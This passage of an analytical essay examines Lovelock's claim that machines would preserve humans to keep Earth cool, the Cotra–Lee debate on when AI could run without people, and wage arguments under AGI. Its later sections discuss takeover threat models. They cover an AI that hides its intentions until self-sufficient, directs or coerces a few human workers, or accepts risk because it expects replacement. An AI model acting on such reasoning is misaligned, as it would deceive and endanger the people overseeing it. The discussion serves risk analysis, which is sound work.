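Here ΔT is the warming in degrees and r is the ratio of the new carbon dioxide level to the old one. The constants 13.7 and 0.25 are traditional values, though newer studies suggest that temperature matters less. If each doubling of carbon dioxide warms the planet by 3 °C, a twofold effect gives about 5 °C of warming and a tenfold effect about 18 °C. A hundredfold effect gives about 35 °C, which would put Earth's average near 50 °C, but it requires so much carbon dioxide that the formula is no longer reliable. *Climate Cycling on Early Mars Caused by the Carbonate-Silicate Cycle* (2016) uses a more careful model and puts the warming at about 7 °C if land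 plants disappeared.

Lovelock is right that life cools Earth a great deal, but the warming from losing it would take at least tens of thousands of years. Volcanoes and other natural vents supply about 330 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, less than a hundredth of what people emit. In that model, 7 °C of warming would require roughly 13 trillion tonnes more carbon dioxide in the air than before industrialisation. That would take about 40,000 years to build up even if weathering stopped completely and the sea absorbed none of the gas. The 18 °C case would take at least 380,000 years. *Long Term Planetary Habitability and the Carbonate-Silicate Cycle* (2018) describes the thermostat as working over more than a million years.

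Some effects would be much faster. If every land plant died and rotted, the carbon dioxide in the air would rise by about half before the sea took up some of it, enough for a little under 2 °C of warming. But living forests also cause some warming, because they are dark and absorb sunlight, and because they add water vapour to the air, which traps heat. *Biotic Control of Earth's Climate* (2025) says that on short timescales the warming from the extra humidity can outweigh the cooling from the carbon that plants take up.

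Ocean plankton may also cool the planet quickly. They release gases that help clouds form, and clouds reflect sunlight. If this effect is large, killing the plankton could warm the planet within weeks. But machines could respond by brightening clouds artificially, which researchers have already simulated.

The Sun is changing even more slowly. It has become about 30% brighter over four billion years, according to Retallack (2022) in *Biotic Enhancement of Weathering over the Past 3.7 Billion Years*. It now brightens by around 1% every hundred million years, which is far too little to matter over a century.

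Estimates of how much longer land plants can survive have grown since Lovelock first worked on the problem. In 1982, he and Michael Whitfield estimated about 100 million years. Caldeira and Kasting (1992), in *The life span of the biosphere revisited*, estimated 0.9 to 1.5 billion years, and Graham and colleagues estimate up to 1.86 billion.

The earlier studies mostly predicted that plants would die from a lack of carbon dioxide. As the Sun warms the planet, weathering rock removes more carbon dioxide from the air, until too little is left for photosynthesis. This is a basic weakness in relying on life to cool the planet, because the cooling uses up the carbon dioxide that plants need. Graham and colleagues find that plants may instead survive until the heat kills them, if weathering responds only weakly to temperature or strongly to carbon dioxide.

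All of these periods would seem even longer to a machine that thought 10,000 times faster than we do. Lovelock admitted to Powell, in *At 100, James Lovelock Has New Ideas About Gaia and Earth's Future*, that the time before the Sun overheats Earth would seem an eternity to the machines, and that they might not worry about it. That is a serious problem for his argument, which says they would keep us alive because they worry about overheating.

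Lovelock's best answer is that accidents could happen sooner. An asteroid or a huge eruption might kill so much life that the planet lost its ability to remove carbon dioxide. But unless the disaster itself released an enormous amount of the gas, it would build up slowly enough to give machines thousands of years to respond. Lovelock thought it very unlikely that Earth's average temperature would approach 47 °C in the imaginable future.

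### Chips, sunshades and crushed rock

The third step, that machines need a cool planet, depends more on Earth's oceans than on the limits of electronics. Lovelock accepts that electronic life could in theory stand perhaps 200 °C, but he argues that an ocean planet can't get that hot and stay usable. Once the average temperature passes about 50 °C, he argues, more water evaporates, the vapour traps more heat, and Earth moves towards the state of Venus. Meanwhile, hot water and steam would corrode almost everything. He gives the limit as 47 °C in one place and 50 °C in another, and the book has no citations, as the London Review of Books complains.

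Lovelock underestimates how much heat chips can withstand. Manufacturers already sell chips for cars that work at 125 °C, and NASA engineers have kept simple silicon carbide circuits running for three weeks at about 460 °C in a chamber that imitates the surface of Venus. Those circuits are far cruder than a modern processor, but processors could also be kept in refrigerated buildings, as many are now.

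Lovelock may also underestimate how much heat plants can survive. Graham and colleagues describe a grass that stays healthy even when its roots are kept at 65 °C for ten hours a day for weeks, if a certain fungus lives in it and a certain virus lives in the fungus. But they agree with Lovelock that an Earth hot enough to kill all land plants would be close to losing its oceans. Machines that wanted to stay on the surface would have good reason to prevent that.

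However, although machines and living things share an upper temperature limit, machines can tolerate much more cold. A planet at −40 °C would suit most computers well, since cold air carries away their heat and frozen water causes little corrosion, but it would kill nearly all plants. A machine that cooled Earth for its own benefit might therefore make it much too cold for us.

The fourth step is weaker, because machines could cool Earth in other ways, such as with aerosols or shade. In 2006 the astronomer Roger Angel proposed a cloud of trillions of thin, transparent discs, each about 60 centimetres across and weighing about a gram. They would sit between Earth and the Sun, more than 1.5 million kilometres away, and bend 1.8% of the sunlight away from Earth, roughly cancelling the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The whole cloud would weigh about 20 million tonnes, and each disc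 might last around 50 years.

At that rate, cancelling 7 °C of warming would take somewhat under 50 million tonnes of discs, and cancelling 18 °C would take about 120 million. Replacing the larger cloud every 50 years would mean launching 2.4 million tonnes a year. That is far more than today's rockets can launch, but tiny compared with the billions of tonnes of material that industry already handles, and it would take very little effort for an AI able to take Mercury apart.

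Newer designs, none of which has been built, try to reduce the launches. In 2023, István Szapudi suggested tying a shade to a captured asteroid as a counterweight, so that only about 35,000 tonnes would have to come from Earth. Another 2023 proposal is to throw about ten million tonnes of Moon dust a year between the Earth and the Sun.

A shade can also offset the warming from a brighter Sun, which plants can do only until they starve or overheat. The shade would eventually have to block about a tenth of the sunlight to hold Earth's temperature steady for another billion years.

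Machines could even replace the weathering. To absorb all the carbon dioxide that volcanoes release, they would have to crush and dissolve about half a billion tonnes a year of olivine, a common mineral that reacts readily with the gas. People mine well over ten times as much coal each year. The rock would have to dissolve completely, which is harder than crushing it, but a few large mines might in principle do the long-term cooling that Lovelock thought would save the biosphere.

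Asked about the brightening Sun in BBC Science Focus' interview *James Lovelock*, Lovelock said the machines might put up mirrors, and that such projects would be "well within their capability". The Economist's *Cyborgs will save humanity, says James Lovelock* reports that he thinks they would both preserve organic life and do geoengineering. But if mirrors can keep the Earth cool, he needs another reason for the machines to preserve organic life.

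Machines would have a decent reason to keep the biosphere in the early years. Forests and plankton already exist and maintain themselves, while a sunshade needs an industry to build and maintain it. If that industry failed, the heat would return within years. A careful machine might keep the biosphere until it had something better, and perhaps longer as insurance. But the biosphere would be a poor backup for a broken sunshade, because weathering works thousands of times too slowly to replace it.

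Machines might also leave Earth. Lovelock imagines them asking why they should live here, since oxygen is a nuisance to them and there is "far too much water for comfort". He suggests they might move to Mars. But in the BBC Science Focus interview, he said that nowhere in the Solar System would be better than Earth, and certainly not Mars. That is plainly true for people but doubtful for machines, because orbit offers constant sunlight, no rust and plenty of room. Machines living in orbit would not need Earth's climate.

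### Needing plants is different from needing people

Even if all these objections fail and machines do need a living planet, they would need humans only if the cooling depended on people, and microbes, lichens, soils and plants do almost all of it. The London Review of Books likewise says it is "not at all clear" that humans are necessary. According to Appleyard, a 1975 article that Lovelock co-wrote held that Gaia would carry on without humans, who would die without it.

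We now emit over a hundred times as much carbon dioxide as volcanoes do, and we are the main cause of warming on any timescale shorter than thousands of years. A machine that needed Earth to stay cool would have a strong reason to stop our emissions. It could do that by building us clean power stations or by getting rid of us, and the need for cooling alone gives it no reason to prefer the first.

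Lovelock replied, in BBC Science Focus, that people contribute to the system "more on the intelligence level than the metabolic level". Plants capture energy and remove carbon, while humans notice problems and work out how to fix them. No other species discovered the hole in the ozone layer or could deflect an asteroid. On this view, machines would join a project that humans had already started and would continue to work with them as colleagues.

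This is the best version of his argument, and it could be true for a while. Early machines might well depend on human scientists, instruments and factories to understand and manage the planet. But Lovelock also says that the machines will soon be thousands and then millions of times more intelligent than we are. If our contribution is thinking, it will lose most of its value once machines think much better than we do. His reply therefore supports only the claim that machines would need us "initially at least".

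The comparison with Kew Gardens doesn't show that machines would need humans. People keep the plants at Kew because they find them beautiful or interesting, not because London depends on them for oxygen. If machines kept humans for similar reasons, they would be doing so because they valued us. Lovelock hopes they would, but gives no argument for expecting it. A botanical garden is also an uncomfortable model because it can preserve a species with a few dozen specimens, which have no choice about where they live.

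Lovelock does not expect the arrangement to last. He suggests that the machines may later replace plants with electronic equivalents that make electricity, or with trees that bear batteries instead of fruit. Oxygen would run low and the sky would turn brown. "Eventually, organic Gaia will probably die," he writes, and he doesn't expect the machines to grieve for us.

This fits Lovelock's general theory better than it fits the promise of peace. *Observational evidence that a Gaia-type feedback control system with proportional-integral-derivative characteristics* (2018), which claims that such a system operates on Earth, quotes his 2003 definition of Gaia as keeping the planet habitable "for whatever is the current biota", meaning whatever happens to be alive. If machines count as alive, a planet that suits only machines would satisfy the definition. *What Can We Learn from James Lovelock's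 latest book Novacene*, an admiring essay, quotes him as saying that the purpose of self-regulation would no longer be to sustain "our form of biosphere alone".

It is also unclear how long Lovelock thought the new age would last. Powell reports about a billion years, while Appleyard says about a century. If it is a century, the age would end before volcanoes on a dead Earth could warm the planet by a tenth of a degree, and the slow cooling from weathering would not matter to the machines.

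Reviewers disagreed about how seriously to take the book. The Economist found it "mind-stretching". The London Review of Books called it "a bit nuts" and objected that Lovelock never considers that people might cut their emissions in time. Grinspoon, who defends Gaia, doubts the forecast about machines because it relies on untested assumptions about how brains work and what consciousness is. That doubt matters less here, since a machine wouldn't have to be conscious to build a sunshade.

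## Could AI systems keep themselves running without people?

Lovelock thought machines would need people "initially at least". The most obvious need is for labour, because people run the power stations, repair the data centres and make the chips. AI would no longer need that labour once it was self-sufficient, meaning that it could keep multiplying even if every human died. Ajeya Cotra proposed this milestone in the post *Self-sufficient AI* (5 January 2026).

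The milestone depends on what people have already installed as well as on what AI can do. Suppose an AI could run a power station by steering robots, but the owners still employed people. If those people died, the site would have no robots and the power would soon fail. Cotra expects such delays in adoption to last no more than a couple of years in the AI industry, which faces little regulation, likes new technology and would save time and money by automating.

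### From power stations to new science

AI systems would first have to keep the electricity on. Robots would have to maintain the power stations, the grid and the data centers, and eventually replace them all.

AI systems could at first multiply by improving their own code so that more copies fit on the same chips. Once no more would fit, they would need more chips. Making these would require mining very pure quartz, turning it into silicon wafers, and etching circuits into the wafers with lithography machines, which print patterns with light. The new chips would need new buildings and power stations. Robots would wear out doing all this, so other robots would have to build their replacements.

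Growth would also bring new problems. The best ores would run out, industry would heat and pollute its surroundings, and a large solar storm could damage the grid. Cotra therefore thinks lasting growth would require new science. The machines might eventually run on microscopic, bacteria-like devices that copy themselves within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen.

The designers of the lunar factory faced the same problem of closure, though machines on Earth would start with a complete industry around them. It is hard to say where that industry ends, a difficulty Clara Collier raised when she moderated *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate between Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee. Chipmakers have a strong reason to automate their plants, but those plants depend on many thousands of parts from firms that may have much less reason to automate theirs.

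Cotra argues that general-purpose robots could do the physical work needed to keep AI systems running. Programmers once wrote separate software for arithmetic and chess, but language models learned to code, write essays and answer history questions at about the same time, through the same broad training. If robots learn physical work the same way, nobody will have to automate every valve factory separately. That seems reasonable, but her forecast depends on a kind of robot that nobody has built yet.

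### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not by early 2036, and possible within five years. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, puts the chance of it within twenty years at less than 10%. His median forecast is fifty years, and he gives a 10 to 20% chance that it will never happen.

Lee is cautious because he has seen robots that worked well spread slowly. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where small wheeled robots made by Starship delivered lunches, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. They needed no breakthrough, but they still aren't everywhere. He suspects that repairs and human help made them less profitable than they looked. Waymo's driverless cars could handle 99% of situations about ten years ago, but predicting when they would handle 99.99% proved very hard.

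The two also disagree about why humanoid robots aren't more useful. Cotra thinks the main problem is their software. If she is right, better AI could quickly make existing robots useful, because a company can update all of them at once. Lee thinks their bodies are also far behind ours, especially their hands. Dancing is fairly easy for a robot, but picking up something fragile requires exactly the right force, which people gauge with the many touch sensors in their hands.

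Collier cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argues that engineers don't have the sensors to record what a skilled hand feels, so they can't collect the data to train a robot. Others answer that a robot might manage with different senses. Self-driving cars, for example, make up for their lack of human eyes with radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers.

Recent news from Tesla suggests that robots' AI and hardware are both still a problem. In October 2026, Elon Musk said the company would start delivering its Optimus robot to outside customers around the end of 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). He said the AI, mechanical design and reliability all needed more work. The hand was the main design problem, because fingers must be soft enough to handle delicate objects but survive constant wear, and they can't heal.

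Tesla has installed most of a production line designed for a million robots a year. According to The Information's *Tesla’s Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins*, Tesla had raised output roughly tenfold in a few months but still struggled to make the robots reliably. To train the AI, Tesla plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 robots practise tasks in what it calls an Optimus Academy.

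Chinese companies sound more confident about robot hands. AgiLink, a spin-off from the robot maker AgiBot, has made over 15,000 hands, according to City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share*. It has launched a hand that it says can sense touch over its whole surface. If the hand works well, it could help collect the data that Brooks says is missing. But these claims are poor evidence that it can match a human hand or would survive years of factory work.

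Durability is Lee's other main doubt about robot bodies. A human body can work for decades, but a robot that has to go back to the factory every week with a worn elbow motor isn't worth buying. Musk's own list of unsolved problems supports Lee, since it includes making sure Optimus doesn't wear out after a month of use. Lee allows that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most jobs, though people might have to redesign the world's machines with bigger knobs.

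### What people still do in chip plants

Even perfect robots would need to know what to do, and much of that knowledge is tacit, meaning that people have it but have never written it down. Lee imagines everyone in the semiconductor industry disappearing and leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. Thousands of workers in Taiwan each know things such as which settings keep a particular machine from failing.

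Cotra replies that companies would already have trained AI on this work, because automating it is profitable. She adds that AI might also become so good at learning that it could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Her first reply seems stronger. In Lee's story the experts vanish overnight, whereas real AI systems could spend years working beside them. The need for tacit knowledge is therefore a serious obstacle for an AI that suddenly loses all its human workers, but a smaller one if people have been handing over the work gradually.

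A strike in April 2026 showed roughly how much chip plants rely on people. Many workers at Samsung's complex in Pyeongtaek, South Korea, missed a night shift after a protest. Output fell by 58% for chips made to order for other companies and by 18% for memory chips, according to union figures that Samsung neither confirmed nor denied. The figures appear in Rambler's *Забастовка в Южной Корее ударила по производству чипов Samsung*, a Russian news report that relays Reuters. Clubic's *Samsung a trouvé la solution aux grèves dans ses usines de mémoire* (2026), a French article, attributes the difference to the heavier automation of the memory plants.

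This resembles Cotra's test of removing people and seeing how far output falls, but it was much too limited to answer the question. Some staff still came to work, and a plant can run for one night on repairs people made the day before, though over a year it would need people for much more.

Automation has gone further in packaging, the stage of enclosing finished chips. On the lines that Samsung has converted to run without people, production staff fell by about 85%, and equipment broke down nearly 90% less often. Clubic notes that these are only some of the packaging lines and don't include the plants that etch wafers. Samsung has also begun sharing fault data with more than sixty equipment suppliers so that they can diagnose problems remotely, though technicians may still do that work.

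Elsewhere, people still move materials between floors and unpack deliveries, and in older plants they push wafers around on carts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung, SK hynix, and Micron form unlikely alliance to standardize robot charging*. Engineers and contractors also maintain the equipment. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung forms team dedicated to developing robots for chip plants* reports that Samsung set up a permanent team in September 2026 to develop these robots, probably starting with maintenance. The team is still working out where robots should travel and store parts. Each piece of equipment has its own layout and repair procedure, so someone has to standardise the work first.

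Samsung and SK hynix both want an autonomous chip plant by 2030. If they succeed, that would weaken Lee's example several years before Cotra's date. But such a plant would still need spare parts, chemicals and lithography machines from other companies, and those companies' workers would have to be replaceable too.

### The last 1% of each job

Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99% of many jobs and stop there. A robot bolted to the factory floor is usually cheaper and tougher than a humanoid, so it makes sense to buy one and pay a person to supply it with parts and repair it. A company could then expand for years without needing to replace that person. But AI could sustain itself without people only if these jobs were fully automated, including the parts that companies didn't find worth automating.

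Present-day factories fit this description well. They had a record 5 million industrial robots in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics (2026), and installed more than 600,000 that year. Even South Korea, which uses robots most heavily, has more than nine factory employees for every robot. The federation counted only about 7,000 humanoids sold for industrial and professional use in 2025. According to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*, many did no productive work, and carmakers were testing them individually or in tens.

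Lee would therefore watch for humanoids, which could take over the odd jobs that specialised robots leave undone, while Cotra would count any machine that removes people from the process. Lee would shorten his forecast if cheap, reliable humanoids multiplied quickly, even if they weren't very good. Cotra would lengthen her forecast for robots if general-purpose robotics stopped improving, and she wants a graph of how fast robot hands are improving.

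### If robot production kept doubling

Shipments of humanoid robots are rising quickly. Counterpoint Research (2026) estimates that companies shipped over 22,000 in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. They shipped over 16,000 more from July to September, bringing the year's total above 38,000, according to ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026), a Chinese news report. In all of 2025, 16,000 were installed, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*.

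Other counts differ. Fortune (2026) cites the research firm Omdia's estimate of just over 13,000 for 2025. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists one worldwide estimate of 19,100 and a Chinese industry group's claim that Chinese companies alone shipped over 30,000.

Suppose companies make 50,000 humanoids in 2026, slightly below Counterpoint's projection, that production then doubles every year, and that no robot ever breaks. After n more years, they would have built 50,000 × (2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1) robots. The table shows when the total would pass the 100 million or billion that Lee speaks of needing, as well as a smaller number.

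| Robots needed | If production doubles yearly | If production triples yearly |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10 million | 2033 | 2031 |
| 100 million | 2036 | 2033 |
| 1 billion | 2040 | 2035 |

Production roughly tripled between 2025 and 2026, but most forecasters expect growth to slow. The market research firm IDC (2026) predicts shipments of over 510,000 in 2030, while Bank of America predicts 1.2 million. Yearly doubling would give 800,000, between the two forecasts.

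Cotra and Lee disagree less about how long it would take to build enough robots than about whether a suitable robot already exists. Lee thinks it would take ten to twenty years to get from the first prototype with all the abilities of a human body to 100 million or a billion good robots. If the number of robots doubled every year from 2026, it would reach 100 million in ten years and a billion in fourteen. But Lee doesn't think the prototype exists yet, and his median of fifty years suggests that he expects it to take another thirty or forty. Cotra's date requires robots much like today's to be good enough once they are controlled by better AI.

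The disagreement over current shipments matters little by comparison. If production doubles every year, starting with 30,000 robots instead of 19,100 saves only about eight months. How the robots are used matters somewhat more. In the first half of 2026, over 60% went into entertainment, research and collecting training data, and only 18% into factories and warehouses. Counting only that 18% would delay every date in the doubling column by about two and a half years.

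How quickly robots wear out matters more. If a robot lasted five years, keeping 100 million at work would require 20 million new ones a year, less than a quarter of the world's annual motor vehicle production. If it lasted a month, it would require 1.2 billion a year, about the number of smartphones sold annually. If production doubled every year, it wouldn't reach that level until 2041, and all of that output would go to replacing broken robots. But a reliable robot could work day and night and might do the work of up to four people on forty-hour weeks, which would bring the dates forward by about two years.

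The calculation also leaves out why people buy robots. To reach 100 million by 2036, companies would have to sell 51 million in that year alone, which is more than theme parks and laboratories would buy. Growth would stop well before then unless the robots became useful at ordinary work.

It also treats every robot as a complete substitute for a worker. But 100 million robots that could each do 99% of a job would still leave part of every job undone, and one missed repair at a power station can stop everything that depends on its power. Finally, people build today's robots, so growth in the number of robots doesn't prove that it could continue without people.

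### Why it matters how many people are left

Cotra guesses that AI currently needs tens of millions of people to keep it running, and Lee agreed, but nobody has counted them. She would like researchers to map the whole process, work out how many of these people could die today without affecting the AI systems, and track that number over time.

She cares about the numbers above zero because an AI might take control while it still needed some people. She asked Lee about an AI population sustained by millions of robots and only about a thousand humans. The humans would need no special skills, because they would wear cameras and the AI would tell them what to do through earpieces.

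Lee thinks an AI could in theory run a society this way a decade or more before robots could do everything, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. He thinks it would take far more than thousands of people, probably tens of millions, because the work is so scattered. If the AI needs a mineral from Chile and the robots there can do only 99% of the mining, someone has to be at that mine to do the rest. Other people would have to climb telephone poles and crawl under buildings to replace cables.

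The number of workers an AI needed would affect how much power people kept. An AI that needed tens of millions of workers in many countries would have to keep most of them fed and willing to work, and they could strike, as Samsung's workers did. An AI that needed only a thousand could threaten them, pay them well or find volunteers. Cotra therefore thinks it matters greatly whether the number is a million, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000.

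Even if an AI needed many workers, that need would protect only those workers and the people who kept them alive and working. Ten million workers would be just over 0.1% of humanity.

It may also be hard to tell when AI systems no longer need people. Cotra expects a period in which AI does most of the research, robots are common, and people still do odd jobs, but nobody is sure whether the machines could replace them if they had to. She argues that we shouldn't wait for proof of self-sufficiency before taking precautions.

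### Would killing everyone be suicide?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, has compared losing a conflict with a powerful AI to everyone on Earth falling dead in the same second. AI Impacts, a research group, answered that if this happened in a world like today's, the AI would probably doom itself too. Graphics processing units, the chips that run most AI, last about five to seven years. Replacing them depends on a few specialised firms around the world, and much of their knowledge exists only in their engineers' heads. The electricity grid also needs constant human work.

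The argument is right about the grid, which would fail long before the chips wore out unless robots were ready to run it. But chip lifetime is a weaker limit than it seems. A reader complained that AI Impacts had overlooked obvious partial solutions. One is that an AI with no human customers left could switch off most of its chips and keep them as spares. If chips wear out only in use, running a tenth of them at a time would make the stock last fifty to seventy years instead of five to seven. The AI would still need robots to maintain the power supply and buildings, but it would have decades to learn how to make new chips.

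AI Impacts considers four objections to its own argument. One is that a very capable AI might work out how to do everything itself, but it couldn't be confident of that without practising, so it would be risking its future on untested skills. Practising first would be safer for the AI, but people would notice an AI making chips or running its own grid much more easily than one lying about its goals.

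That reply depends on people being alarmed by what they saw. But Samsung and SK hynix are already trying to build chip plants that run without workers, and they would welcome an AI that made one work. An AI could therefore practise openly if its owners paid for it.

The AI might also force or persuade the right people to keep working until it no longer needed them. AI Impacts thinks this would be hard because so many people in so many countries would have to cooperate. But those people already keep AI running for ordinary wages, so an AI that hid its intentions would only need them to continue.

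Last, the AI might not care whether it survived. AI Impacts replies that people expect an AI to seize power because they assume it has long-term goals, and it would have to survive to pursue them. An AI without such goals would have less reason to attack anyone. AI Impacts concedes that some humans commit murder-suicide, so an AI might too. An AI that expected its makers to replace it next week might also accept a poor chance of surviving without people, because its chance would be even worse if it did nothing.

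So the argument gives an AI with long-term goals a good reason to spare people only until it can manage without them. How much this protects people depends on how long that would take. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think it would not take long. In *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligence could use human infrastructure until it was self-sufficient. It could have existing robots build better robot factories, or use laboratories that make DNA to create its own biotechnology.

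They add that a company can run as many copies of a trained AI as its computers can handle. About 200,000 copies of GPT-5 were probably running in August 2025. They also point out that humans began naked on the savannah and built an industrial civilisation, and that a superintelligence would be smarter and would start with our factories.

Copying solves the shortage of minds, but without robots, even a billion copies of an AI couldn't do physical work such as changing a fuse. The comparison with early humans also overlooks their bodies, which healed, ran on food they could find nearby and had excellent hands. Even so, humans took many thousands of years to build a factory. A superintelligence would start with factories but no hands, and Tesla is struggling to make robotic ones.

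Biotechnology might avoid that problem, since living cells repair and copy themselves. Cotra also takes this route seriously. She imagines a superintelligence directing people and robots in laboratories to make tiny, partly biological machines, which then multiply without humanoid robots. Lee thinks enough intelligent AI would probably find some way, but it might take decades. He compares the human body to a bird. Aeroplanes are better than birds in some respects, but engineers are nowhere near building something that flies as efficiently and can land on a branch.

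Nobody has made a bacterium that can run an AI or build a chip, so this route has no production trend to extend, and we can't learn much about it by counting robots. A superintelligence might need far fewer experiments than human scientists do, but it would still have to wait for cells to grow and tests to finish. Until it succeeded, it would also need people to keep the laboratory supplied and powered.

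## Would human work still be worth paying for?

An AI that could run its own industry would not need human workers, but whoever controlled it might still gain by hiring some. This could be true even if machines did every task better than any person, because a machine that is busy with one task can't do another. Economists explain this with comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. David Ricardo published the idea in 1817 to explain trade between countries.

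### One machine and one person

Suppose a machine can make 20 chairs or 40 shirts in a day, while a person can make 1 chair or 4 shirts. The machine is faster at both. But the machine gives up half a chair for each shirt it makes, while the person gives up only a quarter of a chair. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in shirts.

If both work for ten days and split their time equally, they make 105 chairs and 220 shirts between them. If the person makes only shirts, and the machine spends 4.5 days on shirts and 5.5 on chairs, they make 110 chairs and the same 220 shirts. The person can then give the machine's owner 20 shirts for 8 chairs, and both end up with more:

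| | Chairs | Shirts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Machine's owner, without trade | 100 | 200 |
| Person, without trade | 5 | 20 |
| Machine's owner, with trade | 102 | 200 |
| Person, with trade | 8 | 20 |

The person could not have asked for more than 10 chairs, because the machine could have made those 20 shirts itself by giving up 10 chairs. The same limit applies to wages. The machine needs a tenth of a day to make the four shirts that the person makes in a day. If the machine rents for $1,000 a day, nobody will pay the person more than $100 a day. In general:

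highest wage = machine time needed to do the same work × price of machine time

Better machines reduce the first number, and more machines usually reduce the second. If people keep building machines until one rents for $50 a day, the most the person can earn is $5. The theorem still holds, and trading is still better than not trading, because $5 now buys two chairs (ignoring the cost of wood) and the person could make only one alone. But if food costs $8 a day, a person with no other income will starve.

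### Noah Smith's case for well-paid work

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2024) argues that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI surpassed them at everything, because machine time might stay expensive. He compares AI to a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary but still employs one because his time is worth more spent on deals. For AI, the equivalent of his time is computing power, which people don't need in order to work.

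In Smith's example, a certain amount of compute can provide either a medical appointment worth $1,000 or electrical engineering worth $2,000. A human doctor can provide an appointment worth $200. Using the compute for medicine would mean giving up $1,000 in value, so it makes sense to let the human see the patient, even though the AI's appointment is worth five times as much.

The example depends on there being enough $2,000 engineering jobs to use all the compute. If compute became so plentiful that its best remaining use was worth $500, the AI would see patients too. If five appointments with the human doctor were as good as one with the AI, the doctor could then charge at most $100 for each.

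Readers told Smith that compute would become too cheap for his argument to matter. He replied that more AI would make society richer, and that society would then find ever more valuable uses for compute. But total spending on AI can rise while the price of each unit of compute falls. In a June 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the economist Phil Trammell said that a "pessimistic framing" of Moore's law, the historical trend of ever cheaper computing, is that the value of a computation halves every 18 months. Patel answered with a recent price trend that supports Smith. He said that an H100, a widely used AI chip, cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, because better models had made each chip more useful.

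The wage limit also depends on how much chip time a job takes, and that is falling fast. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, across five benchmarks in maths, science and games. If that applied to a job that cost $1,300 in machine time, it would cost $100 a year later.

For now, though, there isn't enough compute to replace everyone. Epoch AI estimates that the chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million AI agents at once using the best models. Even 171 million agents working day and night would work only as many hours as about 720 million full-time workers, roughly a fifth of the world's workforce. The chips could run billions of agents using cheaper models, however, so Smith's argument is safest for work that only the most expensive models can do.

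Smith says that good jobs are possible but not guaranteed. His argument requires a limit that applies to AI but not to people, and energy and land don't qualify because people need them too. If AI's owners could turn any amount of energy into more compute, they might bid up the price of energy until other people couldn't afford food. He thinks the difficulty of making chips may prevent this, since the cost of a chip plant doubles about every four years. He also thinks governments would probably step in. When he republished *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026, he added that it was in effect an argument for some legal limit on data centres.

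### What the theorem leaves out

Steve Newman, who writes about AI, replied in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* that the principle relies on simplifying assumptions that fail under strong AI. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage*, a response to a similar argument by David Oks, grants that some human labour will keep some value, but objects that nothing follows from this about wages, the number of jobs or who gets the profits.

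Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, explains how wages could fall that far. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means technology that can replace people in every kind of work. Matthew Barnett uses a standard formula for an economy's output:

output = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ

L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, W is land, and A is the level of technology. The exponents add up to 1, and the wage is the extra output from one more worker. Because AGI can do a worker's job, adding AGI is like adding labour.

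Suppose a is 0.6, b is 0.3 and c is 0.1. If AGI multiplied the labour supply by a thousand and nothing else changed, wages would fall by 94%, because a thousand times as many workers would be sharing the same factories. If the number of factories also grew a thousandfold, wages would fall by only half, and technology that was twice as productive would restore them. So wages depend heavily on whether machines can build factories and improve technology as fast as they can copy themselves.

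Barnett thinks they might, and he thinks wages could rise for many years. But he doesn't think technology can improve forever. Growth of even 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slowed, the shortage of land would start to lower wages. With the exponents above, they would fall by about a fifth each time labour and capital both grew tenfold.

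In the past, starvation limited how far wages could fall, because fewer workers meant higher pay for the survivors. If machines can replace the workers who die, wages need not recover. In January 2025, Barnett guessed that wages had a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100. Barnett did not derive these odds from the formula.

Eliezer Yudkowsky adds that the theorem assumes both sides will survive and keep what they own. It shows that trading beats leaving each other alone, but not that trading beats taking the other side's land. European settlers could gain by trading with Native Americans, but in many places they took the land anyway.

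In the example of the chairs and shirts, the machine's owner could gain far more by taking the person's workshop than by trading. In ten days, trade brought the owner two extra chairs. If the workshop had room for a second machine, taking the workshop would bring the owner up to 200 extra chairs, less the cost of the machine. The owner might refrain because of the law, fear of resistance or concern for the person, but the profits from trade would be a very weak reason.

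### Restrepo's economy without essential workers

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo works out what happens to wages if compute keeps growing without limit. Restrepo is a Yale economist who sits on an advisory council for the AI company Anthropic. He assumes that AGI can do all valuable work, given enough compute, and that computers can control machines to do the physical work. Cotra and Lee expect that physical capability to arrive at very different dates.

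Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work is essential to growth, so the economy can't keep growing unless people or machines do more of it or its value rises without limit. His examples include producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure, advancing science and keeping order. Supplementary work is useful, but growth can continue without more of it. He suggests this may include crafts, hospitality, design, judging court cases and academic economics.

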